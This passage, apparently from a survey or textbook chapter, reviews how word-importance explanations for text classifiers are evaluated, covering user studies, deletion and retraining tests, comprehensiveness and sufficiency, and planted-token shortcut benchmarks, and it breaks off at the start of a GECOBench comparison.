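Joshi and colleagues used the key to test a new method that looks for the main patterns in how a model's internal values change from token to token, and ranks tokens by their part in those changes. The calculation doesn't use the logit of any class. In nine comparisons on product reviews and hate speech, the new method found the largest share of the key's words, or tied for it, eight times. But when they masked each method's top-ranked words, the new method's words caused the largest drop in accuracy in only two of the nine comparisons,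 and the smallest drop of the three methods in four.

The share of key words found is also a lenient measure here. For product reviews, it counts the key words among a method's top 20. Some reviews had as few as 15 tokens, and for a review that short, every method's top 20 includes all the key words.

### Guessing the classifier's output

User tests measure whether a ranking is useful to people. The simplest ones collect opinions. In *Improving the Explainability of Neural Sentiment Classifiers via Data Augmentation* (2019), seven graduate students judged whether the words LIME picked explained convolutional networks' predictions on 100 film-review texts. Such ratings measure only how plausible the explanations seem, so a task with a right answer is more informative.

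Nguyen's crowdworkers saw a text with 10 or 20 highlighted words and guessed how a neural network had classified it. The texts were film reviews and posts from two newsgroups, one about Christianity and one about atheism. Many were texts that the network had misclassified; otherwise, people could have done well without the highlights. The table shows the percentage of correct guesses, from 8,100 judgements on film reviews and 7,200 on newsgroup posts.

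| Highlighted words | Film reviews | Newsgroup posts |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.2 | 61.6 |
| LIME with 500 altered texts | 79.8 | 74.0 |
| LIME with 5,000 altered texts | 85.1 | 76.1 |
| Deleting each word in turn | 86.8 | 74.4 |
| Gradient, keeping the sign | 85.1 | 79.0 |

The highlights helped most when the network was wrong. For positive film reviews that it had classified as negative, people guessed correctly 35.5% of the time with ten random words and 78.1% with the ten words whose deletion mattered most. Accuracy also depended on the quality of the ranking, generally falling as Nguyen replaced more of the gradient method's top ten words with random ones.

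However, a faithful list can still mislead people. In one negative review that the network had classified as positive, the ten highlighted words included "quentin" and "clint". Most workers guessed that the network's output was "negative", since they weren't told that it treated these names as signs of a positive review. Nguyen suggests also showing how often each word occurs in each class. Conversely, an unfaithful list can make the output easy to guess. A program could do this by highlighting lexicon words that match the predicted class, whatever words the network had used.

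The best method also depends on the task people are given. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni compared nine methods on convolutional networks that classified product reviews or scientific abstracts. They scored people's answers from −1 (confident and wrong) to 1 (confident and right).

In one task, people saw only the top three words or phrases for a confident prediction and guessed the class. LIME scored 0.69 on reviews and 0.70 on abstracts, against 0.13 and 0.26 for LRP with words and less than 0.1 for random words. In another, the network was unsure, and people had to work out the true class from the evidence for and against its prediction. LIME scored about zero on both datasets, while LRP with phrases scored 0.08 and 0.17. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni think LIME did poorly because it finds convincing words for both classes, which leaves people undecided. LRP's evidence for a wrong prediction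 is often unconvincing, so people rightly reject the prediction.

They also asked people to choose the better of two networks by looking at the highlighted words. For product reviews, the networks had F1 scores of 0.90 and 0.81, yet no method's highlights helped people choose significantly better than random highlights did. This suggests that reading a few explanations may not be enough to identify a bad classifier.

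### Spotting fake reviews

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, tested whether highlights help people improve their own decisions. Crowdworkers judged whether hotel reviews from the collection by Ott and colleagues were genuine or fake, with help from a linear SVM that was 87% accurate. Each version of the test had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews apiece.

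Without help, people were right 51.1% of the time. Highlighting the ten words with the largest weights, without showing the SVM's prediction, improved accuracy only slightly. Showing the prediction alone raised accuracy to 61.9%, and adding highlights to the prediction raised it to 72.5%. Participants who saw the prediction and a statement of the SVM's accuracy did about as well, at 74.6%. If they had always accepted the prediction, they would have reached 87%.

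The highlights seem to have worked mainly by making people accept the prediction more often. With highlights, they accepted it 78.7% of the time. If they had done so at random, without any sense of when the SVM was right, their expected accuracy would have been

$$0.787\times 0.87 + 0.213\times 0.13 \approx 0.712.$$

This is only about one percentage point below the actual result. Randomly chosen highlights also raised the rate at which people accepted the prediction, to 73.4%. Higher accuracy in such a study is therefore weak evidence that people learned anything from the words, and accepting predictions more often would do harm if the classifier were inaccurate.

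### Editing a review to change the prediction

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) used the same kind of reviews in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, but tested what people had learned about the classifier. Participants guessed its prediction for a review, then had three minutes to edit the text to lower the classifier's confidence. They could rephrase "My husband and I" as "We", for example, but couldn't change the experience the review described. Each participant worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews. The highlights appeared only during training, so participants couldn't use them to answer the test.

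The study had 173 participants in seven groups. Five groups worked with a BERT classifier that was 89.8% accurate. One received no explanations, one saw LIME scores and one saw integrated gradients. For the other two, Arora and colleagues trained a linear model, called the student, to reproduce BERT's predictions on 13,700 additional hotel reviews. Its predictions matched BERT's on 88.2% of them. One of these two groups saw words highlighted according to the student's weights, and the other also saw a list of the 20 words with the largest weights for each class.

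In the table, the guesses come from both phases and the editing results from the test phase only.

| Help during training | Correct guesses | Predictions reversed | Average fall in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
| Student's weights | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
| Student's weights and word list | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 |

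None of the explanations made people significantly better at guessing BERT's predictions. When people edited the text, the student model's weights and word list together clearly helped, while the benefit of the weights alone was only marginally significant. Integrated gradients helped people reverse more predictions during training, when the highlights were visible, but not in the test. LIME didn't help in either phase.

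The remaining two groups worked with a logistic regression on TF-IDF features, a simple model whose weights explain its predictions exactly. Seeing the weights during training increased the average fall in the model's confidence in the test from 5.9 to 8.9 points, but again didn't improve people's guesses about what the model would predict.

The linear student model may have helped because its weights were the same in every review. Participants who saw LIME scores or integrated gradients had to work out general rules from 20 separate explanations, while those given the word list saw the rules directly. The list may not have needed to come from a linear model. Combining BERT's integrated gradients over thousands of reviews would also have produced a list for each class, but no group received one.

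## Judging rankings by deleting words

Researchers can also check a ranking without asking people, by removing the top-ranked words and classifying what is left. If the classifier relied on those words, its score for the class should fall quickly. Researchers usually remove words in ranked order and plot the score, or the accuracy over many texts, against the number removed.

The table lists the positive logit from the small network with average pooling when words are deleted from "great cast dull plot". Zeros replace each deleted word.

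| Words removed | LRP order (great, cast, plot, dull) | Saliency order (cast, great, dull, plot) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 | −0.25 | 1.00 |
| 2 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

In this network, each word's LRP score is exactly the amount that the word adds to the logit, so deleting words in LRP's order gives the lowest possible logit at every step. This isn't guaranteed in a network where words interact, so the test becomes informative there.

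### Newsgroup posts with words removed

Arras and colleagues ran deletion tests on three convolutional networks for newsgroup posts, with filters covering one, two or three words. They used the 4,963 test posts with at least 100 words, scored the words once on the full post, and then set up to 50 word vectors to zero. They compared LRP with squared gradients, which rank words as saliency does, and with the average of ten random orders. There were three experiments:

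1. Start with correctly classified posts and remove the words that count most for the true class. Accuracy should fall.
2. Start with misclassified posts and remove the words that count most against the true class. Accuracy should rise.
3. Start with misclassified posts and remove the words that count most for the wrongly predicted class. Accuracy should rise here too.

LRP produced the largest change in all three experiments. In the second, squared gradients did worse than random removal. Squared gradients have no sign, so the words they rank lowest are those with little effect in either direction, not those that are evidence against the class.

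The tests show that LRP is better than an unsigned gradient. But Arras and colleagues didn't test gradient times input, which is nearly the same as LRP in these networks and would probably have done about as well.

In the first experiment, accuracy fell faster for the networks with two-word and three-word filters than for the one with one-word filters. Arras and colleagues suggest that removing a word also damages the phrases around it, and they take the faster drop as weak evidence that the wider filters respond to phrases.

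### Why deletion can't compare models

They chose not to compare the networks with their linear SVM by deleting words. Setting a word vector to zero is a different operation from removing a word from a list of counts, and the same deletion can affect two classifiers very differently.

Suppose one classifier gets a logit of 5 from a single word, while another gets the same logit from five words that contribute 1 each. Removing the top word lowers the first logit to 0 and the second to 4. Both rankings may still be correct, because the larger drop shows only that the first classifier concentrates its evidence in one word.

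For the SVM, deleting a word can also raise the TF-IDF values of the remaining words, because the values are scaled so that every post's vector has length 1. If a post has two words with equal values of 0.71, removing one and repeating the scaling raises the other's value to 1. A deletion test can therefore compare different rankings for the same model, but not rankings from different models.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

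A list of top-k words can also be tested in a single step. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of the predicted class for the text $x$, and let $R$ be the listed words. DeYoung and colleagues defined two measures:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \text{ without } R),$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(R \text{ alone}).$$

High comprehensiveness means that deleting the listed words weakens the prediction. Low sufficiency is better, despite the name, because it means the listed words alone nearly reproduce the prediction. DeYoung and colleagues score a full ranking by averaging each measure over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words.

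The two measures can favour different lists. Suppose a classifier gives these probabilities of "positive" to parts of the review "funny, never dull":

| Text | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| funny never dull | 0.95 |
| funny | 0.80 |
| never | 0.40 |
| never dull | 0.75 |
| funny dull | 0.50 |

As a one-word explanation, "funny" has a sufficiency of 0.15 and a comprehensiveness of 0.20, while "never" has 0.55 and 0.45. The two measures give opposite rankings, but neither is an error. "Funny" has the better (lower) sufficiency because it is praise on its own, and "never" has the better (higher) comprehensiveness because deleting it leaves "dull" without its negation.

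A fair comparison also requires lists of equal length, because a list of every word in the text has a perfect sufficiency of 0.

### Texts with holes

The main objection to all these tests is that a text with missing words is unlike anything in the training data, so the classifier's output may change because the text is damaged rather than because of what the missing words meant.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in images in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant value, the accuracy of a network trained on ordinary photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. So the damaged images still contained most of the information needed for the task, but the original network couldn't use it.

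Removing three words from a review changes the input much less than removing 90% of a photograph, so the effect in text may be smaller. The effect also depends on what replaces the deleted words. The training inputs for Arras and colleagues' networks already included zero vectors, which stood for words without a ready-made vector. A few more zero vectors may have had little effect, though 50 in a post of 100 words probably had a large one.

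Comparing a ranking with random deletion helps because both remove the same number of words, but some deletions distort the text more than others. Removing "not" from "not dull" leaves a normal phrase with the opposite meaning, while removing a verb can leave a sentence that no reviewer would write. A method might therefore beat random deletion by selecting words whose removal produces unnatural text that the classifier handles poorly.

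### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which removes the top-ranked inputs from every training and test example, then trains and tests a new model on the modified data. Because the new model was trained on examples with inputs removed, a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information.

By this test, plain gradients, integrated gradients and a third basic method were no better than random rankings of the pixels. Two methods that combine 15 noisy gradient maps, by averaging their squares or taking their variance, did far better. Simply averaging the maps was worse than using a single map. The test required training 1,350 networks, because it covered 18 methods, five levels of removal and three image collections, with five training runs for each combination.

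Retraining also means testing a different model from the one the ranking explains. Hooker and colleagues reply that if accuracy falls, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy doesn't fall, the ranking may be wrong, or other inputs may carry the same information. For example, a classifier retrained without "dull" can use "plodding", which appears in the same reviews, and lose no accuracy, even if "dull" was correctly ranked first for the original model.

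Their own demonstration on artificial data has a related problem. Each example has 16 features,

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10},$$

and the label depends on the sign of $z$. Only the first four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ are nonzero, so only four features contain the signal, but all 16 share the much stronger noise $\eta$. Hooker and colleagues removed the 12 features without signal first, as the worst possible ranking would. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it didn't fall until the informative features began to go.

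They conclude that the test without retraining wrongly rewards a bad ranking. But the 12 features are suppressor variables, which the best linear model uses to cancel the noise in the other four, so removing them disables that model. After retraining, the model can cancel the noise using the four informative features alone. The test with retraining therefore identifies the features that carry information about the label, not all the features that the original model used.

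*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found another flaw in the image version, a persistent bias related to how blurry the maps are. In text, a retrained model could learn the class from where the gaps are, for example if the top words are mostly adjectives in positive reviews and verbs in negative ones.

### Recomputing the ranking for text

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted the test to text and tried to solve the problem of redundant words. They replace words with a mask symbol instead of deleting them, because the length of a text can be a clue. Their example of redundancy is "The movie is great. I really liked it." After "great" and then "movie" are masked, the second sentence still shows the sentiment.

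Their version therefore works in rounds. It masks the top 10% of the tokens, retrains the model, computes new scores on the masked texts, and masks the next 10%. Once "great" is masked, a faithful method should give "liked" a high score, so that the next round masks it too. A method passes if the model performs worse than it does when random tokens are masked. On records of diabetes patients, which average about 2,200 tokens and are highly redundant, only this version detected that gradients were faithful.

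Madsen and colleagues tested an LSTM and RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on eight datasets, with five training runs for each result. They compared gradient length, gradient times input, integrated gradients and, for the LSTM, attention. No method was consistently best, and the same method could be faithful for one model or task and not for another. Integrated gradients took about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient and were rarely worth the extra computation.

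A method's score is the area between its curve and the curve for random masking, divided by the area it would achieve if its first step lowered performance to the level with everything masked. A score of zero means the method does no better than random masking, and a negative score means it does worse.

Repeated retraining takes computing time, and it also means that the scores after the first round come from new models. The result therefore describes how well a method works for that kind of model and task. It can't show whether the list a developer has already computed for an existing classifier is right. Masking 10% at a time is also a compromise, since some redundant words may be masked in the same step. When the researchers masked one token at a time instead, the results changed but the conclusions didn't.

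### Training on masked text

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) proposes masking words while training the classifier, so that it learns to handle missing words and does not need retraining for the test. The test masks the top tokens, recomputes the scores and repeats. At each step, a separate check looks for signs that the masked text is unlike the model's training data. Without retraining, the test takes little enough computation to apply to a single text, and it examines the model that people will actually use.

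In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to pretraining, when a language model learns from a large general collection of text. Their model, Steerling-8B, learns to restore masked tokens in texts where any proportion of the tokens, from none to all, may be masked. They score a token by how much the output's logit changes when a mask replaces it, and argue that this score is meaningful only if the model was trained on texts with masked tokens.

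On standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. However, Steerling-8B also routes its predictions through human-readable concepts, so this comparison doesn't isolate any performance lost to masking.

Masked training can't help with a classifier already trained without masking. It also changes what deleting a word measures, because a model trained on masked reviews learns to predict the class from the words that remain. If "dull" is deleted from "dull plot, tedious dialogue", the model can still use "tedious" to classify the review as negative. Its output may then hardly change, even if the model relies on "dull" whenever the word is present.

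### Keeping the same number of words

Some tests use the scores themselves to decide how much text to remove. A measure that Zhao and Shan proposed in 2024 uses scores from 0 to 1. It keeps each word vector with a probability equal to the word's score and otherwise replaces the vector with zeros. The sufficiency version measures how closely the model's output then matches its output on the full text, and the comprehensiveness version removes high-scoring words instead.

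Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that a method with higher average scores keeps more words. On long film reviews classified by a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average, integrated gradients kept 18, and value zeroing kept 8. Random scores then beat six of the seven real methods on sufficiency, scoring 0.132 against 0.089 for integrated gradients.

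Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each method and text so that the average of the $m$ scores equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi.$$

For example, scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 average 0.5. Squaring them gives 0.64, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.3, so the expected number of surviving words falls from 2 to 1.2. The ranking of the words stays the same. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

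They applied the corrected measures to two language models, with seven and eight billion parameters, on three classification and two text-generation datasets. On sufficiency, random scores now came last on average for both models. One model's averages ranged from 0.427 for random scores to 0.505 for the best method, and the other's from 0.365 to 0.467. But on comprehensiveness, random scores still matched or beat three of the eight real methods for each model.

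Huang and Chan's own method, which combines gradients with attention, had the highest average comprehensiveness for both models. For one of them, the lead comes from one dataset of yes-or-no questions, where the values are several times larger than on the other datasets. Without that dataset, the method's average is 0.55, below value zeroing and plain attention at 0.57.

Most methods did better than random scores only when $\pi$ was above 0.5. This is discouraging for anyone who wants a short list of top words, because the short list matters most when $\pi$ is small. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the methods put the top words in the wrong order or the models need more context. Their correction makes comparisons between methods fairer, but they acknowledge that texts with zeroed vectors are still unnatural, so the objection about unfamiliar inputs remains.

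### Measures that rank explanations in opposite orders

Even without such artefacts, the measures would sometimes conflict. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this for sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a third measure, infidelity, which tests whether the scores predict how much the output changes. In its simplest form, infidelity compares each word's score $\phi_j$ with the fall in the model's score $s$ when that word alone disappears:

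$$\text{infidelity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(\phi_j - \big[s(x)-s(x\text{ without }j)\big]\Big)^2.$$

Their proof uses an input with four features, which could be four words. The model's score for the full text is 20, and removing one word lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the word. The table gives the sufficiency and comprehensiveness of three explanations, calculated from the top two words of each.

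| Word scores | Top two words | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation is best by one measure, and any two measures rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders. Deleting the first word alone has by far the largest effect, yet that word is missing from the best list by either of the other measures. It works only in combination with other words, since the first two words alone give a score of just 1. Adding a word never lowers the model's score, so the model isn't especially strange.

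Infidelity also depends on the sizes of the scores, not just their order. Doubling the scores in the first row to 24, 6, 4 and 2 leaves the order unchanged but raises infidelity from 0 to 39.5, the worst in the table. It is therefore a poor choice for judging a list of top-k words, which doesn't include the size of each word's effect.

The proof shows that reversals are possible, but not how common they are. Sarpong and Commey note, however, that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful.

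Shanklin and colleagues argue that better measurement won't settle such conflicts, because a list of words can mean either that the prediction depends on these words or that these words are enough to support it. Anyone choosing a measure therefore has to justify it by what the explanation is for. For example, comprehensiveness is the right measure for a developer who suspects that a classifier needs an actor's name to recognise praise, and sufficiency is the right one for a moderator who wants to quote the few words that were enough to flag a post.

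A ranking's intended use may still leave the choice open. Lenders in the United States must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of available credit add 4 to the risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. SHAP splits the 4 points equally between the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either omitted factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either named factor.

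Ranking factors by the effect of removing each one would fix this case but fail when either of two problems is enough to trigger the full penalty. Removing just one would then change nothing, so neither would appear in the notice. Deleting one word at a time fails in the same way on a review that calls a film both "dull" and "tedious", if either word is enough for a negative prediction.

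## Judging rankings with planted words

Deletion tests try to infer which words a classifier relied on from how its predictions change when words are removed. Researchers can also train a classifier to rely on a word they choose. They insert an invented word into some of the training texts, let it determine the label, and check that the trained model follows it. A faithful ranking should then put that word first. Sarpong and Commey value such tests because passages marked by people can't show what a model relies on.

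The planted word is an artificial shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Developers often use word rankings to look for shortcuts, so this test resembles how the rankings are used in practice.

### Making sure the model uses the word

Planting a word doesn't guarantee that a network will use it, as *AttributionLab* (2023) points out. Suppose someone adds "zq1" to every positive review and "zq0" to every negative one. A classifier could still rely on words like "superb" and "dull" instead, and a ranking that left out "zq1" would then be correct.

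Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found this flaw in an earlier image benchmark, where the background revealed whether a picture showed a dog or a bird. A network trained on those images was accurate when given the background alone, the animal alone, or both, although the benchmark's creators expected a correct explanation to highlight only the background.

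To fix this, they make the original content less informative. With two classes, they keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, then add the planted cue according to the new label. A model that ignores the cue has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. With $r = 0.5$, the original content carries no information about the new label, so accuracy well above 50% must come from the cue.

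A model can also use the absence of a planted word. If "zq1" marks positive reviews and nothing marks negative ones, the model can classify a review as negative because "zq1" is missing, and a ranking of the words in that review can't show this. Planting a different word for each class reduces the problem.

### The protocol step by step

Bastings and colleagues turned these ideas into a protocol for text:

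1. Choose a type of shortcut that a ranking should be able to reveal.
2. Copy random texts from a real dataset, insert the shortcut at random positions, and set each label by the shortcut's rule, whatever the text says. Add these copies to the original data, which makes the dataset 20% larger. Also build a test set in which every text contains the shortcut.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data. Check that they do about equally well on ordinary test texts.
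4. Run both on the shortcut test set. The model trained on mixed data should be close to 100% accurate and the other should be at chance.
5. Rank the tokens of each test text with every method.
6. Compare the top of each ranking with the planted tokens.

The tests used three types of shortcut. In the single-token type, "#0" or "#1" determines the class wherever it appears. In the token-in-context type, it does so only if another special token is also present. In the ordered-pair type, both "#0" and "#1" are present, and whichever comes first determines the class. The two-token types imitate shortcuts such as "3 out of 10" in a film review, where "3" alone means little.

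None of the planted tokens occurs in the original data, so no ordinary text contradicts the rule. For the two-token shortcuts, Bastings and colleagues also put one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so the model learns that one token is not enough.

The researchers used three datasets. SST-2 has film-review sentences of about 20 tokens, and IMDB has film reviews about ten times as long. Toxicity has Wikipedia comments, 9% of them toxic, and a single toxic phrase makes a comment toxic. For each combination of dataset and shortcut, they trained an LSTM and a BERT model. On the shortcut test sets, the LSTMs averaged 99.95% accuracy and the BERT models 99.91%, and no model scored below 99.7%. Models trained without the shortcuts all scored 50% on these sets. The shortcuts lowered average accuracy on ordinary test texts by at most 0.6 percentage points.

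This check is less conclusive for a token in context. Every text in that test set contains the context token, so a model that relied only on "#0" or "#1" would also be 100% accurate. The training data discourages this, but testing the models on texts with "#0" or "#1" and without the context token would have shown whether they used the context.

### Results for each method

Precision@k is the share of the top $k$ tokens that are planted, where $k$ is the number of tokens in the shortcut. Mean rank is how far down the list one has to read, on average, to find every planted token. The best possible mean rank is 1 for a single-token shortcut and 2 for the others. If two planted tokens rank 1st and 13th, precision is 50% and the rank is 13.

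The tables give precision in percent, with the mean rank in brackets. For integrated gradients, "zero", "unknown", "mask" and "padding" (the symbol that fills up short texts) are the reference inputs. LIME replaces words with the unknown or mask symbol or deletes them, and the number is how many altered texts it used. These are the results for BERT:

| Method | SST-2 single | SST-2 context | SST-2 pair | IMDB single | IMDB context | IMDB pair | Toxicity single | Toxicity context | Toxicity pair |
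|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length (L1 or L2) | 99 (1) | 99 (2) | 100 (2) | 99 (1) | 87 (2) | 96 (2) | 99 (1) | 99 (2) | 100 (2) |
| Gradient mean, logit | 41 (12) | 44 (21) | 42 (21) | 41 (132) | 38 (203) | 41 (206) | 41 (48) | 45 (70) | 44 (72) |
| Gradient mean, probability | 43 (13) | 45 (21) | 42 (21) | 39 (134) | 34 (204) | 41 (204) | 44 (43) | 46 (74) | 44 (72) |
| Gradient times input | 29 (17) | 58 (17) | 31 (24) | 59 (106) | 35 (214) | 50 (189) | 41 (33) | 43 (88) | 47 (69) |
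| Integrated gradients, mask, logit | 71 (2) | 58 (13) | 71 (6) | 99 (1) | 62 (110) | 61 (82) | 69 (4) | 50 (63) | 47 (40) |
| Integrated gradients, mask, probability | 48 (5) | 37 (14) | 56 (8) | 80 (17) | 34 (115) | 48 (93) | 27 (31) | 27 (64) | 29 (50) |
| Integrated gradients, padding, logit | 79 (4) | 27 (18) | 14 (14) | 28 (120) | 47 (243) | 27 (141) | 36 (3) | 46 (92) | 18 (31) |
| Integrated gradients, padding, probability | 81 (3) | 18 (18) | 10 (15) | 21 (114) | 31 (219) | 14 (153) | 16 (11) | 37 (83) | 12 (47) |
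| LIME, unknown, 100 | 89 (1) | 80 (8) | 71 (7) | 91 (3) | 62 (94) | 44 (67) | 67 (6) | 54 (82) | 51 (28) |
| LIME, unknown, 3,000 | 98 (1) | 88 (7) | 77 (5) | 99 (2) | 77 (97) | 71 (56) | 100 (1) | 59 (77) | 78 (21) |
| LIME, mask, 3,000 | 98 (1) | 62 (13) | 78 (5) | 93 (13) | 76 (105) | 67 (52) | 99 (1) | 58 (80) | 70 (12) |
| LIME, deletion, 100 | 83 (2) | 61 (13) | 63 (6) | 96 (1) | 62 (97) | 53 (55) | 59 (9) | 54 (83) | 40 (42) |
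| LIME, deletion, 3,000 | 94 (1) | 63 (13) | 65 (4) | 100 (1) | 78 (96) | 74 (27) | 94 (1) | 59 (78) | 58 (28) |

Integrated gradients from zero have no row because their results were almost identical to those of gradient times input. The LSTM results are very different:

| Method | SST-2 single | SST-2 context | SST-2 pair | IMDB single | IMDB context | IMDB pair | Toxicity single | Toxicity context | Toxicity pair |
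|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6 (11) | 10 (16) | 10 (17) | 0 (120) | 1 (161) | 1 (162) | 3 (27) | 7 (36) | 6 (36) |
| Gradient length (L2) | 95 (1) | 50 (11) | 51 (15) | 100 (1) | 50 (22) | 52 (50) | 37 (2) | 54 (26) | 56 (13) |
| Gradient mean | 28 (7) | 23 (21) | 28 (20) | 25 (152) | 27 (123) | 20 (153) | 59 (6) | 48 (31) | 60 (21) |
| Gradient times input | 100 (1) | 76 (8) | 92 (3) | 100 (1) | 35 (212) | 81 (24) | 100 (1) | 68 (16) | 88 (5) |
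| Integrated gradients, zero, logit | 100 (1) | 72 (11) | 83 (6) | 99 (1) | 67 (118) | 80 (97) | 100 (1) | 95 (3) | 95 (3) |
| Integrated gradients, zero, probability | 93 (1) | 69 (11) | 68 (8) | 78 (3) | 66 (118) | 76 (97) | 100 (1) | 93 (3) | 87 (9) |
| Integrated gradients, unknown, logit | 100 (1) | 87 (6) | 71 (12) | 100 (1) | 71 (112) | 79 (94) | 100 (1) | 71 (29) | 78 (20) |
| Integrated gradients, unknown, probability | 100 (1) | 82 (8) | 77 (10) | 100 (1) | 70 (117) | 63 (117) | 100 (1) | 64 (39) | 63 (36) |
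| Integrated gradients, padding, logit | 100 (1) | 77 (10) | 85 (6) | 99 (1) | 67 (126) | 79 (100) | 100 (1) | 68 (26) | 67 (20) |
| Integrated gradients, padding, probability | 95 (1) | 74 (10) | 78 (7) | 83 (2) | 67 (126) | 75 (105) | – (1) | – (44) | – (32) |
| LIME, unknown, 100 | 98 (1) | 80 (7) | 83 (4) | 92 (2) | 50 (99) | 62 (67) | 93 (1) | 58 (13) | 59 (34) |
| LIME, unknown, 3,000 | 100 (1) | 84 (6) | 85 (4) | 100 (1) | 66 (82) | 80 (40) | 100 (1) | 85 (8) | 66 (33) |
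| LIME, deletion, 100 | 93 (1) | 68 (8) | 74 (9) | 77 (7) | 50 (120) | 60 (75) | 97 (1) | 69 (9) | 44 (32) |
| LIME, deletion, 3,000 | 100 (1) | 72 (7) | 77 (8) | 99 (1) | 73 (76) | 77 (50) | 100 (1) | 96 (2) | 70 (33) |

The integrated gradients figures are for 100 steps. Using 1,000 steps made a clear difference only for BERT with the mask reference, probabilities and a token in context, where precision rose by 11 points on SST-2 and 13 on IMDB. LIME was at most 6 points less precise with 1,000 altered texts than with 3,000.

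Bastings and colleagues think others dismissed gradient length, the usual form of saliency, too hastily. For BERT, it was the best method or within a point of the best in all nine tests. Pezeshkpour and colleagues had considered it unsuitable because it has no sign. They used the gradient mean and a version of integrated gradients instead, and found single planted tokens in SST-2 only 12–13% of the time.

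Gradient times input did badly on BERT. It seems to have given the planted token an extreme score in most texts, but often with the wrong sign. On SST-2 it ranked the single planted token first in 29% of texts, yet the mean rank was 17, so the average rank in the other 71% must have been about 24, which is close to last in such short texts. The same calculation gives about 257 for IMDB and 55 for Toxicity, also near the bottom. If the sign was the problem, sorting by absolute value would have found the token, but Bastings and colleagues ranked by signed scores.

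A method that works on a simple shortcut can fail on a slightly harder one. For the LSTM, gradient times input always found the single token in IMDB reviews, but its precision was only 35% for a token in context. Gradient length scored close to 50% on all the LSTM's two-token tests, which is what a method would get if it always found one token and missed the other.

### Why saliency did badly in 2017

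In the 2017 comparison by Yuan and colleagues, saliency's top word was in the sentiment lexicon for at most 30% of the film reviews in MR. In a separate test on BERT, saliency ranked the planted token first in 99% of texts. Both results can be true because the tests used different answer keys, texts and networks.

Scoring against the lexicon could penalize saliency for correctly picking an actor's name. The model does, however, demonstrably use the planted tokens.

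Saliency's lack of a sign also matters less in these texts. A film review can contain both praise and criticism, and saliency does not distinguish between them. In a text with a planted token, that token alone determines the label, so there is little opposing evidence to confuse with it.

Whether saliency finds a planted word also depends on the network. With one-word filters and average pooling, a word's gradient doesn't grow with its contribution. Suppose we add "zq1", with the word vector (30, −1), to "great cast dull plot". In the small example network, it contributes 12 to the new logit of 13. But its saliency is 0.40, compared with 0.45 for "cast", so saliency still ranks "cast" first. A network trained on planted words might give "zq1" its own filter with a large weight, and its gradient would then stand out. Bastings and colleagues didn't test a convolutional network, but their LSTM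 results show that saliency's success doesn't carry over to every architecture.

Yuan and colleagues' tweets are close to an unplanned test of this kind, because each tweet contained the hashtag word that revealed its class. Max-pooled saliency gave the top rank to an expert-marked word in only 51% of the tweets. But nobody checked that the network relied on the hashtag, so this is weaker evidence than a planted token would provide.

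### Sentences in three gendered forms

*GECOBench* (Wilming, Schulze and colleagues, 2024; revised January 2026) uses ordinary words instead of invented tokens, which look nothing like ordinary language. It takes 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of popular classic books and gives each a male, a female and a non-binary version. The task is to identify the version. Apart from changes in grammar, the versions differ only in their gendered words, so only those words can predict the label.

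Each of the two datasets has 4,830 sentences. In one, every gendered word changes, so "She touches the heart of her Aunt" becomes "He touches the heart of his Uncle". In the other, only words referring to the subject change, which gives "He touches the heart of his Aunt". The second task is harder because the model has to work out which gendered words refer to the subject.

Wilming and colleagues compared BERT models that differed in which parts they had trained, and added a small model with a single attention layer:

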